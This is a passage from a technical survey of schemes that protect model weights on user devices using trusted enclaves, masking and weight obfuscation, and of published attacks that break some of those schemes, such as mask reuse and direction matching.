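In the same test, copies stolen from TEESlice were 1.32 times as accurate as those stolen from a full enclave, and membership inference was no better than random guessing. The accuracy gap was larger for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where the copy stolen from TEESlice reached 30.9%, compared with 14.6% for the full enclave. The attacker trains a ResNet18-based network against TEESlice and a VGG16 against the full enclave, so the difference may come from the better starting network rather than a leak. When Li and colleagues varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 on CIFAR-100, they found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and the full enclave.

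On average, 3.4% of the model's arithmetic ran in the enclave. Li and colleagues summarise the saving over earlier schemes as tenfold, but it depends on the attack. The saving is larger for preventing model stealing, where earlier schemes had to run at least 82% of the arithmetic in the enclave. For preventing membership inference, it is about sixfold compared with hiding deep layers.

The gain in speed is harder to read. On the same desktop as in their earlier timings, TEESlice processed 6 to 56 times as many images per second as the whole model in the enclave. The largest gains were for VGG models, which TEESlice had replaced with a ResNet18 backbone, so part of the gain came from running a different network. ResNet18 itself gives a fairer comparison:

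| ResNet18 | Images per second |
|---|---|
| Whole model in the enclave | 8 |
| TEESlice | 47 to 65 |
| Unprotected, on the GPU | 289 |

TEESlice was 6 to 8.5 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave, but still 4 to 6 times slower than the unprotected model. The slices are small, but they took two-thirds of the time spent inside the enclave. TEESlice needed 32 to 64 MB of protected memory, which fits in an old SGX enclave.

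Accuracy usually changed little. The average relative loss was 0.34%, leaving out AlexNet, which improved because ResNet18 is a more capable network. But on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.8% for ResNet18 and from 81.0% to 76.5% for ResNet34, well beyond the 1% that the pruning rule is supposed to allow. An owner of a large model would have to find a backbone of similar quality. Accuracy also depends on having slices inside the network, not only at its end. eNNclave, an earlier system, used a public backbone with private weights only in the final layer, and its accuracy fell by 34% on average in tests by Li and colleagues.

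TEESlice requires the owner to control training, so a company can't apply it to a model it has already trained or bought. It also requires a public model close enough to the private task that small additions can make up the difference. A developer that trains a large model from scratch, and whose main asset is that model's weights, has no public backbone to put on the GPU.

### Language models

This method suits low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which many companies already use to adapt language models. In LoRA, the owner leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes XW + XAB for an input X. The GPU can compute XW with public weights, while the enclave computes XAB. For one of the 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in Llama-3-8B, thin matrices of rank 4 contain about 33,000 private weights, compared with nearly 17 million public ones.

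Li and colleagues use these pairs of thin matrices as slices. They prune the pairs whose weights have the smallest total size, because importance numbers are hard to train in these models. They tested the LoRA version on four vision transformers, image classifiers with the same block structure as a language model. After pruning, the slices accounted for 0.089% of the arithmetic, and the average relative accuracy loss was 0.235%. They separately tested TEESlice on BART, an older language model, using three text-classification tasks. Stolen copies averaged 55.5% accuracy, almost the same as the 56.1% when the full model was in the enclave, compared with 81.5% when the model was unprotected.

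These results are encouraging for security, but the 0.089% figure is a poor guide to speed because it counts only the slices. Every linear layer of the backbone still needs a round trip, since the enclave performs the non-linear steps and adds the slices' output. For Llama-3-8B, that means the same 256 crossings per token as in the earlier worked example, however small the slices are. The vision-transformer tests did not measure running time.

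Attention between tokens causes a further difficulty because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the user's input. The enclave therefore can't compute the masks' effect in advance, as it can for a fixed weight matrix. Li and colleagues propose replacing attention in some layers with a simpler version that multiplies the data only by fixed weights. During training, a number for each layer sets the mix of the two versions, and the owner replaces ordinary attention in the layers that depend on it least. Replacing it in too many layers makes the model noticeably worse. The enclave would still have to compute attention itself in the other layers.

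### Choosing the hidden weights after training

Owners of finished models still need a method that doesn't involve retraining them. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, return to hiding part of a trained model but choose the part separately for each model. They work with tensors, here the weight matrix or set of filters of a single layer, and give each one a score:

score = average contribution of its weights to learning × (1 − similarity to the public model)

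The first factor measures how much recent changes to the weights reduced the training error. For the second, the owner compares heat maps that show which image regions the private and public models rely on at that layer. A tensor that behaves the same in both models gets a low score because the attacker can download an equivalent.

The owner then hides the highest-scoring tensors and simulates a theft. A full simulation takes about 100 rounds of training, but on average the first 11 or so show whether the copy is learning as slowly as it would if the whole model were in the enclave. The owner looks for the smallest set of hidden tensors that keeps the copy's accuracy within one percentage point of that baseline. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, this set contained about 8% of the weights. Hiding the four deepest layers didn't stop the theft, even though they contain more than 85% of the weights.

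The hidden tensors either run in the enclave or go to the GPU in disguise, depending on which is faster. The enclave masks only those features that differ noticeably between training records and other records. Sun and colleagues measured the time per image for ResNet18 on a HiKey 960, a development board with a phone processor and 64 MB of enclave memory:

| Method | 32 × 32 image | 128 × 128 image | 224 × 224 image |
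|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the enclave (Occlumency) | 0.30 s | 1.37 s | 3.82 s |
| All linear layers disguised on the GPU (GroupCover) | 0.93 s | 1.08 s | out of memory |
| TensorShield | 0.12 s | 0.63 s | 0.86 s |

For the smallest images, moving all the linear layers to the GPU was three times slower than leaving everything in the enclave. A phone's GPU is not much faster than its CPU, so using it saved less time than the masking and transfers added. In TensorShield, transfers took less than 7% of the time. Masking took 36 to 42% for the two larger image sizes, and for the smallest images TensorShield avoided it by keeping the hidden tensors in the enclave. Across the models tested on this board, TensorShield was on average 4.3 times faster than Occlumency and 5.9 times faster than GroupCover. It used 7% more energy than an unprotected model on the GPU.

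Sun and colleagues tested TensorShield against the same kind of attacker that Li and colleagues used, with a public model and queries limited to 1% of the training data. Stolen copies were 1.03 times as accurate as those stolen from a full enclave, and membership inference worked no better. These results are much better than those for DarkneTZ or Magnitude. However, the owner chooses the hidden tensors by simulating a standard attack called Knockoff Nets, and the evaluation used the same attack. A thief with a better method might get more out of the exposed weights, which were still trained on private data. The tests also covered only convolutional image classifiers.

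Independent tests would help, but research on attacks focuses less on theft of intellectual property than research on defences does. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that half of the proposed defences address such theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, argue that hiding only some of the weights leaves a model open to attack. They cite earlier work showing that a trained layer's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size. Replacing the important weights with random values leaves visible clusters, so an attacker can find the replaced weights and retrain only those. Their system disguises all the convolution weights on the GPU and keeps in the enclave only the information needed to undo the disguise. The GPU returns the results of every layer, including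 those of decoy filters, so somewhat more data moves between the GPU and the enclave than with ShadowNet.

Zheng and colleagues assume a stronger attacker than Li and colleagues do, one with public models and up to 10% of the training data. Their tests include comparisons at 1%. They claim that their disguise reduces stealing to random guessing. That seems too strong, since someone with a public model and a tenth of the training data could presumably train a useful classifier without attacking the protected one. They also claim 16% less overhead than schemes with comparable protection, but someone left a drafting note beside that number asking for the concrete value, so it may be only a placeholder.

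## Masking the data sent to an untrusted GPU

An attacker who sees the unmasked inputs and outputs of a hidden layer can solve for its weights, so TEESlice and similar systems add secret noise to whatever leaves the enclave. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) introduced this technique to hide a user's private data, rather than the model's weights, from the remote server processing the data. It assumed that the server already had the model.

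### How Slalom hides the input

The user sends an image to an SGX enclave on the server. Both the enclave and the server's GPU have the weights. Before any image arrives, the enclave generates a new random mask R for each linear layer with weights W and computes RW. As in the masking scheme outlined earlier, it then masks each layer's input X, sends X + R to the GPU, subtracts RW from the returned (X + R)W, and applies the non-linear step itself.

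With ordinary numbers, X + R would leak information about X. If the noise lies between −100 and 100 and the GPU receives 103, the hidden number must be at least 3. Slalom avoids this by computing with whole numbers modulo a prime p, so that results wrap around like hours on a clock. Suppose p is 7 and the GPU receives 2. The hidden number could be 5 with a mask of 4, or 0 with a mask of 2, and every other value from 0 to 6 has exactly one mask that fits. If the enclave picks masks uniformly at random, the masked value reveals nothing about the hidden number. This is called a one-time pad, and the enclave must use each mask only once, because subtracting two inputs with the same mask cancels the mask and reveals the difference between the original inputs.

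Neural networks use fractions, so Slalom multiplies weights and inputs by 256 and rounds them to whole numbers. Its prime p is 2²⁴ − 3, about 16.8 million. This is larger than any value that occurred in the tested networks, so the true results don't wrap around and the enclave recovers them exactly. The rounding reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. The GPU also has to compute modulo p, and Slalom does this in double precision, which is slow on consumer GPUs.

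Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop processor with a TITAN XP GPU. When the enclave masked the data and checked the GPU's results, the image classifier VGG16 ran 10.7 times faster than it did entirely in the enclave. A variant of MobileNet, a network designed to need little arithmetic, ran 4.1 times faster. The GPU accounted for at most a tenth of the running time, and VGG16 transferred more than 50 MB between the enclave and the GPU for each image.

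These speed-ups exclude the time to prepare the masks. Computing RW takes as many multiplications as computing XW, so the enclave still does as much multiplication as it hands to the GPU, but does it in advance. It encrypts the results and stores them outside its own memory. For VGG16, each image needs its own set of 13.6 million numbers, or about 54 MB at four bytes each. Tramèr and Boneh therefore recommend private inference for servers that receive data at irregular intervals and can prepare masks while idle.

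### Checking the GPU's answers

The GPU could also return wrong results. Slalom detects this with the random-vector check described earlier, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. For a claimed result Y, the enclave compares Ys with X(Ws), where s is the secret random vector. If Y is wrong, then Y − XW has at least one nonzero entry. The test misses the error only if the entry of s that multiplies this nonzero entry has the one value that cancels the other terms in that row. If the enclave chose each entry of s from N possible values, the chance of this is at most 1 in N.

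The weights don't change between inputs, so the enclave can compute Ws once and keep it. Each check then needs only one multiplication per input number and one per output number. For the last feed-forward matrix of a block in Llama-3-8B, which has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, that is 18,432 multiplications instead of 58.7 million. Slalom runs the test twice per layer and picks each entry of s from about a million possible values, so a GPU that returns wrong results for a 50-layer network has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing every check. The enclave also no longer needs the weights, which reduces its memory use for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB.

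The integrity check doesn't require preparing masks, so using it alone made VGG16 up to 20.3 times faster than running the whole network in the enclave.

### From hiding inputs to hiding weights

Slalom hides the input but gives the weights W to the GPU in plaintext. This doesn't help in the device setting, where the customer already knows the input and wants the weights. Masks can help a model owner only in combination with another secret, such as a part of the weights that stays in the enclave or the order in which the owner shuffled them. The masks then stop the attacker from working out that secret from the data.

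*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) keeps part of each important weight matrix on the trusted side. It splits the matrix using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components ordered by size. The trusted side keeps the largest few components, and the GPU gets the sum of the rest. If the trusted side keeps 10 components of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it does about 82,000 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for the whole matrix. The trusted side masks the data it sends to the GPU, as in Slalom, and adds the two partial results.

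Removing fewer than 10 components from a single layer raised some models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from around 10 into the thousands. When Refael and colleagues fine-tuned damaged versions of Phi-2 on a public dataset, the versions with 92 to 97.5% of the model on the untrusted side did not recover. This is a weaker test than the attack with a public checkpoint, where the thief starts with good approximations of the missing parts.

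SLIP's security proof assumes that the GPU follows the protocol and that the exposed part of the model is of no real help to a thief who can already query the model. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the first assumption by adding checks to guard against a GPU that deviates from the protocol. The second remains an assumption, supported by experiments like the one on Phi-2.

The published procedure for a whole network also sends unmasked data to the GPU whenever the next layer is not split. If the layers before and after a split layer are not split, the attacker sees that layer's unmasked input and output and can usually solve for its weights despite the masks. To prevent this, an owner would have to split several consecutive layers.

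Refael and colleagues measured SLIP's speed in a simulation, with a cloud server as the trusted side and a Llama2 reduced to its feed-forward layers. The customer's device took 150 milliseconds, the network 71 and the server less than 1. These times exclude the overhead of preparing the masks, which they acknowledge is high.

### TransLinkGuard: weights in a secret order

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts all the large weight matrices on the GPU, but with their rows or columns in a secret order. If the owner reorders the rows of W as third, first, second, a layer's input (a, b, c) must reach the GPU as (c, a, b) to give the right answer. The enclave stores the order and rearranges the data to match.

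Rearranging data before every multiplication would need many crossings. TransLinkGuard needs only two round trips per block, because most of the shuffles cancel out. In a Llama model, a block works like this:

1. The block's input reaches the GPU in a secret order P. The rows of the query, key and value matrices are in the same order, so the GPU obtains correct queries, keys and values and computes attention by itself.
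2. The columns of the attention module's output matrix are also in order P. The GPU can therefore add the output to the block's input, as Transformers do, and pass the sum through the first two feed-forward matrices. This produces A, in normal order.
3. The rows of the last feed-forward matrix, W_down, are in a second secret order. The GPU sends A to the enclave, which adds a mask R, shuffles the result into that order, and sends it back.
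4. The GPU multiplies and obtains AW_down + RW_down.
5. The enclave subtracts RW_down. It puts the result, along with the sum from step 2, into the secret order of the next block and returns them to the GPU.

Without the mask in step 3, the attacker could compare A with its shuffled version, match up the numbers and read off the order.

For Llama-3-8B, this design needs 128 crossings per token, half as many as in the earlier worked example. The number of values that cross falls from 69,632 to 40,960 per block. This doesn't save bytes, because each number takes four bytes in modular arithmetic instead of two, but for a single user the number of crossings matters far more. Attention scores don't cross, because the design isn't meant to hide the customer's data from the customer, so the GPU can compute attention on unmasked data.

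Li, Xie and colleagues tested the design against a thief who copies the exposed weights and retrains them with 1% of the training data. Over 20 combinations of model and task, stolen copies were on average 1.01 times as accurate as those stolen from a model wholly in the enclave. For the four older systems they tested, this ratio was between 1.73 and 2.23. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an unprotected Llama2-7B answered 42.7% correctly and the stolen copy 0.5%. A thief who knew the design and trained a replacement for the enclave's step reached 5.3%. The researchers did not try to recover the secret order mathematically in these tests.

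The paper calls the overhead negligible because the enclave performs only about 0.01% of the arithmetic for Llama2-7B. That figure is a share of operations, not a measured time, and it excludes computing RW_down, which the paper leaves to the model provider or to the enclave in an offline phase.

### The cost of a fresh mask

Computing RW_down is the most demanding step. Saini and colleagues built the enclave's side of such a system on a server with SGX. For Llama-3-8B, W_down takes up 224 MB in four-byte integers, more than the whole protected memory of an older enclave. Computing a fresh mask takes 70 milliseconds per layer, as mentioned earlier, which adds up to more than two seconds per token across 32 layers. For the 405-billion-weight Llama-3.1, the matrix takes up 3.25 GB and the computation takes nearly a second per layer, which would be about two minutes per token over the model's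 126 layers. Saini and colleagues give 32 seconds, apparently because they assumed 32 layers.

Their enclave code used a single thread and took 70 milliseconds, which works out to fewer than 2 billion operations per second. The server CPU in Chen and colleagues' comparison can do over a trillion. Modular arithmetic is slower than ordinary arithmetic, but better code would surely narrow that gap.

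Better code can't entirely remove the overhead of masking. W_down contains about 27% of the weights in a block's linear layers, so an enclave that computes every mask on the spot does at least 27% of the multiplications it would need to run those layers itself. Even if crossings took no time and the GPU were infinitely fast, the linear layers would run less than four times faster than in the enclave.

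Slalom prepares masks in advance. The enclave can regenerate R from a short secret seed, so it stores only the mask's effect, which for W_down is 4,096 numbers per layer. For Llama-3-8B, this is about 0.5 MB per token. At the speed Saini and colleagues measured, a device that prepared masks for eight hours overnight would have enough for roughly 13,000 tokens and would need nearly 7 GB to store them. That might be enough for someone who asks a few questions a day, but not for an office that uses the model constantly.

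### Reusing ten masks

There is a much cheaper way to produce masks that look new. At start-up, the enclave stores K random masks, R₁ to R_K, together with their effects R₁W to R_KW. For each use it draws random coefficients and adds up the stored masks:

R = c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + … + c_KR_K

Since multiplication by W is linear, the same coefficients give the effect:

RW = c₁(R₁W) + c₂(R₂W) + … + c_K(R_KW)

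The enclave no longer needs W. If W has d_in rows and d_out columns, each stored mask has d_in numbers and its effect has d_out, so the memory per layer is

K × (d_in + d_out) × bytes per number

Storing K = 10 masks for W_down in Llama-3-8B takes 10 × (14,336 + 4,096) × 4 bytes, or about 0.7 MB. The number of multiplications falls by a factor of about 300, and Saini and colleagues measured a drop in time from 70 milliseconds to 0.23. A TEE with 128 MB could hold at most about 56 masks per layer for the whole model, even if it stored nothing else.

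The difference in speed for the complete model is large. The test machine had an Intel Xeon Silver 4309Y and an NVIDIA A100:

| Llama-3-8B with a TransLinkGuard-style design | Fresh masks | Ten stored masks |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second, 8 requests at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

Although the enclave does only a tiny share of the arithmetic, even the faster protected version is about 13 times slower than an unprotected model, which Saini and colleagues list at 240 tokens per second.

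### Why the stored masks fail

Each combined mask looks random on its own, but all of them are mixtures of the same K stored masks. If masks could shift points in a room only parallel to the floor, an observer couldn't tell where the points had been on the floor plan but could still see their original heights. In Llama-3-8B, the masked data have 14,336 dimensions, so ten stored masks leave 14,326 of them unprotected.

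Saini and colleagues use this to recover TransLinkGuard's secret orders:

1. The attacker sends the enclave a vector of zeros in place of A. The enclave adds a mask, shuffles it, and returns what is now just a shuffled mask.
2. After K such queries, or one or two more in case some masks happen to be redundant, the attacker knows the whole space in which the masks lie. From this the attacker builds a filter that removes anything in that space.
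3. The attacker sends a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The filter removes the mask from the reply, and what remains shows where the shuffle moved the 1.
4. Repeating this for each of the 14,336 positions reveals the order of W_down's rows.
5. The same method, applied to the enclave's second step, reveals the order used in the next block. The attacker then continues block by block.

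The first block's order is available from the start, because the attacker can see the shuffled token vectors that enter the model.

The attack fails with fewer than K samples of the masks and always succeeds once the attacker has learned the whole space. Its running time grows with the width of the matrix:

| Model | Queries for one order | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
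| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama-3-70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

Recovering the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B one after another would take a little over three hours, plus the time for the second order in each block. The 126 layers of the largest model would take about nine days. The attack program was single-threaded, so a multithreaded version could be faster. The reconstructed Llama-3-8B scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the original, and ran at full speed without the enclave. Unlike the thefts in the previous section, this attack needs no public checkpoint and no training, and it recovers the actual weights.

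Saini and colleagues ran the attack on a simulation of the protocol, not on a deployed product. The attack breaks a fast implementation that reuses a small set of stored masks, but not one that uses each mask only once. TransLinkGuard's paper doesn't prescribe reusing a small set. Similarly, the attack breaks SLIP only if masks are reused, and SLIP's proof requires a new random mask each time.

### What the attacker needs to reach

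The attack assumes that the attacker can choose what the enclave masks and read the reply. This is realistic in the device setting, because the customer controls the GPU that supplies A and receives the masked version. The attacker doesn't need to break the TEE or measure its timing. But thousands of queries made of zeros and single ones look nothing like normal use, and Saini and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave could detect them and slow down or end the session.

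Filtering out odd queries would probably not be enough, because the attacker also sees every genuine A unmasked. With more than 14,336 of these vectors, some linear combination must equal zero. The same combination of the enclave's replies contains only masks, so the attacker can learn the space the masks span without sending a suspicious query. In a language model each token supplies one such vector, so a few long documents might be enough. How well this works would depend on how varied the genuine data are.

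Two other obvious defences fail. If the enclave mixes a random subset of the stored masks each time, the attacker needs more samples, but the masks still lie in the same space. If it stores more masks, the attack time grows only in proportion to their number, and the enclave soon runs out of memory.

### Hidden test questions in SOTER and TSQP

SOTER, one of the partitioned systems described earlier, uses a similar shortcut to check the GPU's results. Its enclave stores ten random inputs for a layer along with the correct outputs. During inference, it combines the ten inputs into a new test input, called a fingerprint, and hides it among the genuine data. The enclave can work out the fingerprint's correct output from the stored outputs, so it can detect a GPU that tampers with everything it receives. TSQP, a 2025 system for networks with low-precision weights, uses the same method.

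An attacker can find the fingerprints just by observing the batches. The attacker collects two separate sets of batches and computes which directions they share. Genuine data differ between the sets, but the fingerprints in both come from the same ten vectors. The attacker then returns correct results for any vector in that shared space and tampers with the rest. In Saini and colleagues' simulation of SOTER, this worked every time once the attacker had enough samples. The simulation used random numbers in place of genuine data. Real activations have patterns that recur across inputs, which could make the fingerprints harder to isolate.

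Slalom's check also reuses a secret, but this is safe because the vector s and the product Ws never leave the enclave. An attacker who controls the GPU learns only whether each result passed the check. For W_down in Llama-3-8B, two such vectors and their products would take about 0.15 MB, a fifth of the memory needed for ten fingerprints. A designer who can use exact integer arithmetic therefore has little reason to prefer fingerprints.

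### Getting single-use masks from elsewhere

No comparably efficient method exists for masks, since the GPU must receive the masked data. Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could compute the effects of single-use masks and send them to the enclave in batches. This removes the flaw but makes the device depend on a network connection. At 0.5 MB per token, a 500-token answer would require downloading about 260 MB, and the prompt would need masks too.

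The server would also have to multiply every mask by W_down, which accounts for more than a quarter of the arithmetic in the model's linear layers. A company willing to pay for that could instead run the whole model on its own hardware and send the customer a few kilobytes of text. Remote masks would still make sense for customers who want to keep their prompts on their own machine, because the server can prepare the masks without seeing the prompts.

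## Disguising the weights stored on an untrusted GPU

Masks hide the data that the enclave sends out, but the weights on the GPU need separate protection. Weight obfuscation stores a disguised matrix W̃ on the GPU in place of the weight matrix W. The GPU computes XW̃ for an input X, and the enclave uses a secret key to recover XW from the result.

### What the enclave can afford to undo

Adding secret random noise R to every weight would hide W well, but the GPU would then return XW + XR, and the enclave would have to subtract XR. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. The enclave can't compute XR in advance either, because X changes with every token. Slalom can precompute the terms it subtracts because its masks multiply fixed weights.

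A usable disguise therefore needs a pattern that lets the enclave undo it with far less work than the multiplication it gave the GPU. In a linear layer, each column of W produces one number in the output, so the enclave can easily reverse simple changes to whole columns. The table below gives the enclave's work per token for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, which needs 16.8 million multiplications.

| Disguise | Multiplications or divisions to undo it |
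|---|---|
| Columns in a secret order | 0 |
| Each column multiplied by its own secret number | 4,096 |
| Multiples of one secret vector added to all columns | 8,192 |
| Noise added to 1% of the weights | 168,000 |
| Noise added to every weight | 16.8 million |

Some systems also change the key periodically to limit how long an attacker can study one disguise. Each change requires disguising the matrices again and sending them to the GPU. For Llama-3-8B, the transfer alone would take about 290 milliseconds at the link speed assumed earlier, which is too slow to do for every token.

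### How published systems disguise weights

SOTER multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number, and the enclave divides the layer's result by that number to undo the disguise. TSQP scales the columns of a matrix, so its enclave reverses the scaling for each output number. TransLinkGuard, covered in the previous section, relies on secret reordering. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lists CoreGuard, a 2025 scheme for language models by several of the TransLinkGuard researchers, among the designs that mainly scale and reorder.

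ShadowNet, built for convolutional image classifiers, combines a secret transformation of the weights, Λ, with a mask M on the input. The GPU receives X + M and the disguised weights W̃ = WΛ, and returns Y′. The enclave has already computed MW̃. As Saini and colleagues describe this kind of recovery, it subtracts the mask's effect and then reverses the transformation:

Y = (Y′ − MW̃)Λ⁻¹

As in TransLinkGuard, the mask stops an attacker from working out the disguise by comparing the data before and after the enclave's step.

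GroupCover (2024) disguises a layer's convolution filters by mixing them with one another. *Amulet* reports that GroupCover's designers had attacked earlier disguises by searching for similar filters and clustering them, and that neither GroupCover nor ShadowNet supports Transformers.

SOTER, TSQP, ShadowNet and GroupCover return to the enclave repeatedly during an inference, so their speed depends on the device as much as on the disguise. In Sun and colleagues' phone-board tests, GroupCover was sometimes slower than running the whole model in the enclave.

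### Why scaling and reordering fail

Suppose a layer in a public checkpoint has two columns, (3, 4) and (4, −3). Private fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 3.9) and (4.1, −2.9). The owner then doubles the first column, halves the second and swaps them, so the GPU holds (2.05, −1.45) and (6.2, 7.8).

The attacker compares the disguised columns with the public ones by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

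| Column on the GPU | Similarity to public (3, 4) | Similarity to public (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (2.05, −1.45) | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| (6.2, 7.8) | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Scaling and swapping the columns didn't change their directions, so the matches are obvious. The attacker can also estimate the scale by comparing lengths. The vector (6.2, 7.8) is 1.99 times as long as (3, 4), and dividing by that ratio gives (3.11, 3.91), which is very close to the private column and includes most of what fine-tuning changed. The right match is also easy to find among real columns, because they contain hundreds or thousands of numbers and two unrelated ones are usually almost perpendicular.

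Pengli Wang and colleagues used this in an attack called ArrowMatch, described in *Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security 2025). The attacker matches each disguised column with its public counterpart, then adjusts the lengths using a small dataset labelled by querying the protected model. Like the attacker with a public checkpoint in the 2024 tests of partitioned inference, this one relies on the private model being a fine-tuned version of a public one. According to Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that all five of the widely used lightweight defences they examined preserved directions. Zhou and colleagues name TransLinkGuard and SOTER as targets of the attack.

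Zhou and colleagues, whose own attack ends with the same matching step, later applied TSQP's scaling and TransLinkGuard's reordering to four Transformer models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Over ten combinations of model and dataset, the stolen copies averaged 90.5% accuracy for TSQP and 90.6% for TransLinkGuard, compared with 91.1% for a thief who had all the weights in plaintext and 62.5% for one who had only the public checkpoint. In every case, the thief could also train on 1% of the original training data.

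### ArrowCloak

Wang and colleagues proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, that changes the direction of every column:

1. The enclave picks secret numbers k₁ to kₙ and forms a shared vector v = k₁w₁ + … + kₙwₙ, a weighted sum of the private columns.
2. For each column wᵢ, it picks a positive number pᵢ and another number qᵢ and computes pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.
3. It puts the resulting columns in a secret order and gives them to the GPU.

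The enclave can undo this cheaply because v is the same for every column. For one input row x, and with the columns back in their original order, the GPU's result for column i is

yᵢ = x · (pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv) = pᵢ(x · wᵢ) + qᵢ(x · v)

The enclave wants x · wᵢ, so it rearranges this to

x · wᵢ = (yᵢ − qᵢ(x · v)) / pᵢ

The product x · v is a single number, which the enclave uses for every column. For a whole prompt X, the enclave computes one matrix-vector product, Xv, and does some scaling. Liu and colleagues calculate that for BERT-base, a small language model, the correction takes 0.20% of the arithmetic that the enclave would need to run the same matrix multiplications itself.

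The time it takes is a different matter. Zhou and colleagues built a prototype with an enclave and a GPU and measured one block of BERT-base, apparently with a 768-token input:

| Step under ArrowCloak | Time |
|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 67 ms |
| Multiplication on the GPU | 6 ms |
| Transfers between enclave and GPU | 390 ms |
| Recovering the results in the enclave | 461 ms |

The enclave ran Python and exchanged data with the GPU's program through sockets, so better engineering would surely reduce these times. But the block's linear layers need only about 11 billion operations for an input of that length, which the server CPU in Chen and colleagues' comparison could do in about 9 milliseconds. The 0.20% figure therefore doesn't show that using the GPU saves any time. *Amulet* also puts ArrowCloak's latency at roughly 1.5 times that of TSQP.

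### How the shared vector gives the weights away

ArrowCloak shifts every column along the same line. The shifts differ in size, but together they form a rank-one matrix, which is a matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. Liu and colleagues showed in August 2026 that an attacker can find this vector and remove it. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, has four steps:

1. The attacker subtracts the average column from all the disguised columns and uses singular value decomposition to find the direction in which they vary most. This direction is almost exactly that of v.
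2. The attacker removes the part of each column that lies along this direction, in both the disguised matrix and the public checkpoint. In BERT-base, where these columns have at least 768 numbers, this costs one dimension out of at least 768.
3. The attacker computes the cosine similarity of every disguised column with every public one and finds the best overall one-to-one matching. This reveals the secret order.
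4. For each matched pair, the attacker fits p and the size of the shift. Subtracting the shift from the disguised column and dividing by p gives an estimate of the private column.

The first step works well because v is the sum of many columns, which makes it long. Liu and colleagues used coefficients between 0 and 4 when they checked the length of v. With those coefficients, v would be about 70 times as long as a typical column in a layer with 768 columns, so the shifts would dominate the rest of the matrix. In every protected layer of three models, the estimated direction was within 0.032 degrees of the true one.

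| Model and task | Columns matched correctly | Original accuracy | Accuracy of the copy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs in 100 classes | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The attack's lowest match rate in the tests was 99.92% of the columns, in a model that outlines areas in medical images. The output of that model's copy agreed 98.35% with the original's. The attack matched essentially every column in two fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In an emoji test, the copy drew the same main subjects as the original but often different accessories and backgrounds, perhaps because small errors in the weights build up over the many steps of image generation.

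ArrowRevelio needs only the disguised weights and the public checkpoint, not queries or training data. Attacking BERT-base took 11.5 seconds. The running time of the slowest steps grows with the cube of a matrix's width, so a matrix with 4,096 columns would take about 150 times as long as one with 768, but probably still less than a minute.

The attack fails without the right checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues used a GPT-2 checkpoint from an independent training run, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%, close to guessing between two answers. But a thief can easily recognise the right checkpoint, because the best match for each column is then clearly better than the second-best. A company that trained its model from scratch and never published a related version would be safe from this matching step. Other attacks might still work against ArrowCloak,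 since the thief could still remove the shared direction.

### The argument from Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues had also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. The problem is to find a set of secret whole numbers from many linear equations in them, each with a small random error. The arithmetic is modular, as in Slalom. Researchers believe no efficient method exists for solving LWE.

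To base a scheme's security on the hardness of LWE, a designer must show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve LWE. According to Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with ArrowCloak's equation and rewriting it to resemble LWE. At most, this would show that someone who can solve LWE can break ArrowCloak. It doesn't rule out easier attacks such as ArrowRevelio.

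The rewritten equation also isn't a proper LWE problem. Converting the weights to whole numbers multiplies one side by an extra scale factor, so the two sides no longer match. LWE also requires errors that are independent of the rest of the equation. In ArrowCloak, the changes made by fine-tuning serve as the errors, and these changes and the disguised matrix both depend on the private weights.

Wang and colleagues had checked whether these changes followed a bell curve and varied enough. In Liu and colleagues' BERT-base model, all 73 protected layers passed both checks, but the attack still matched every column. Most layers of the image models failed the bell-curve check.

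### Adding more shared vectors

An obvious fix is to shift the columns along many secret directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, whose masking space has 768 dimensions. The last column of the table below is based on their estimate that, with r directions, the enclave does r/512 as much arithmetic as it would if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

| Shared directions | Columns matched correctly | Same answer as the original | Enclave's arithmetic |
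|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
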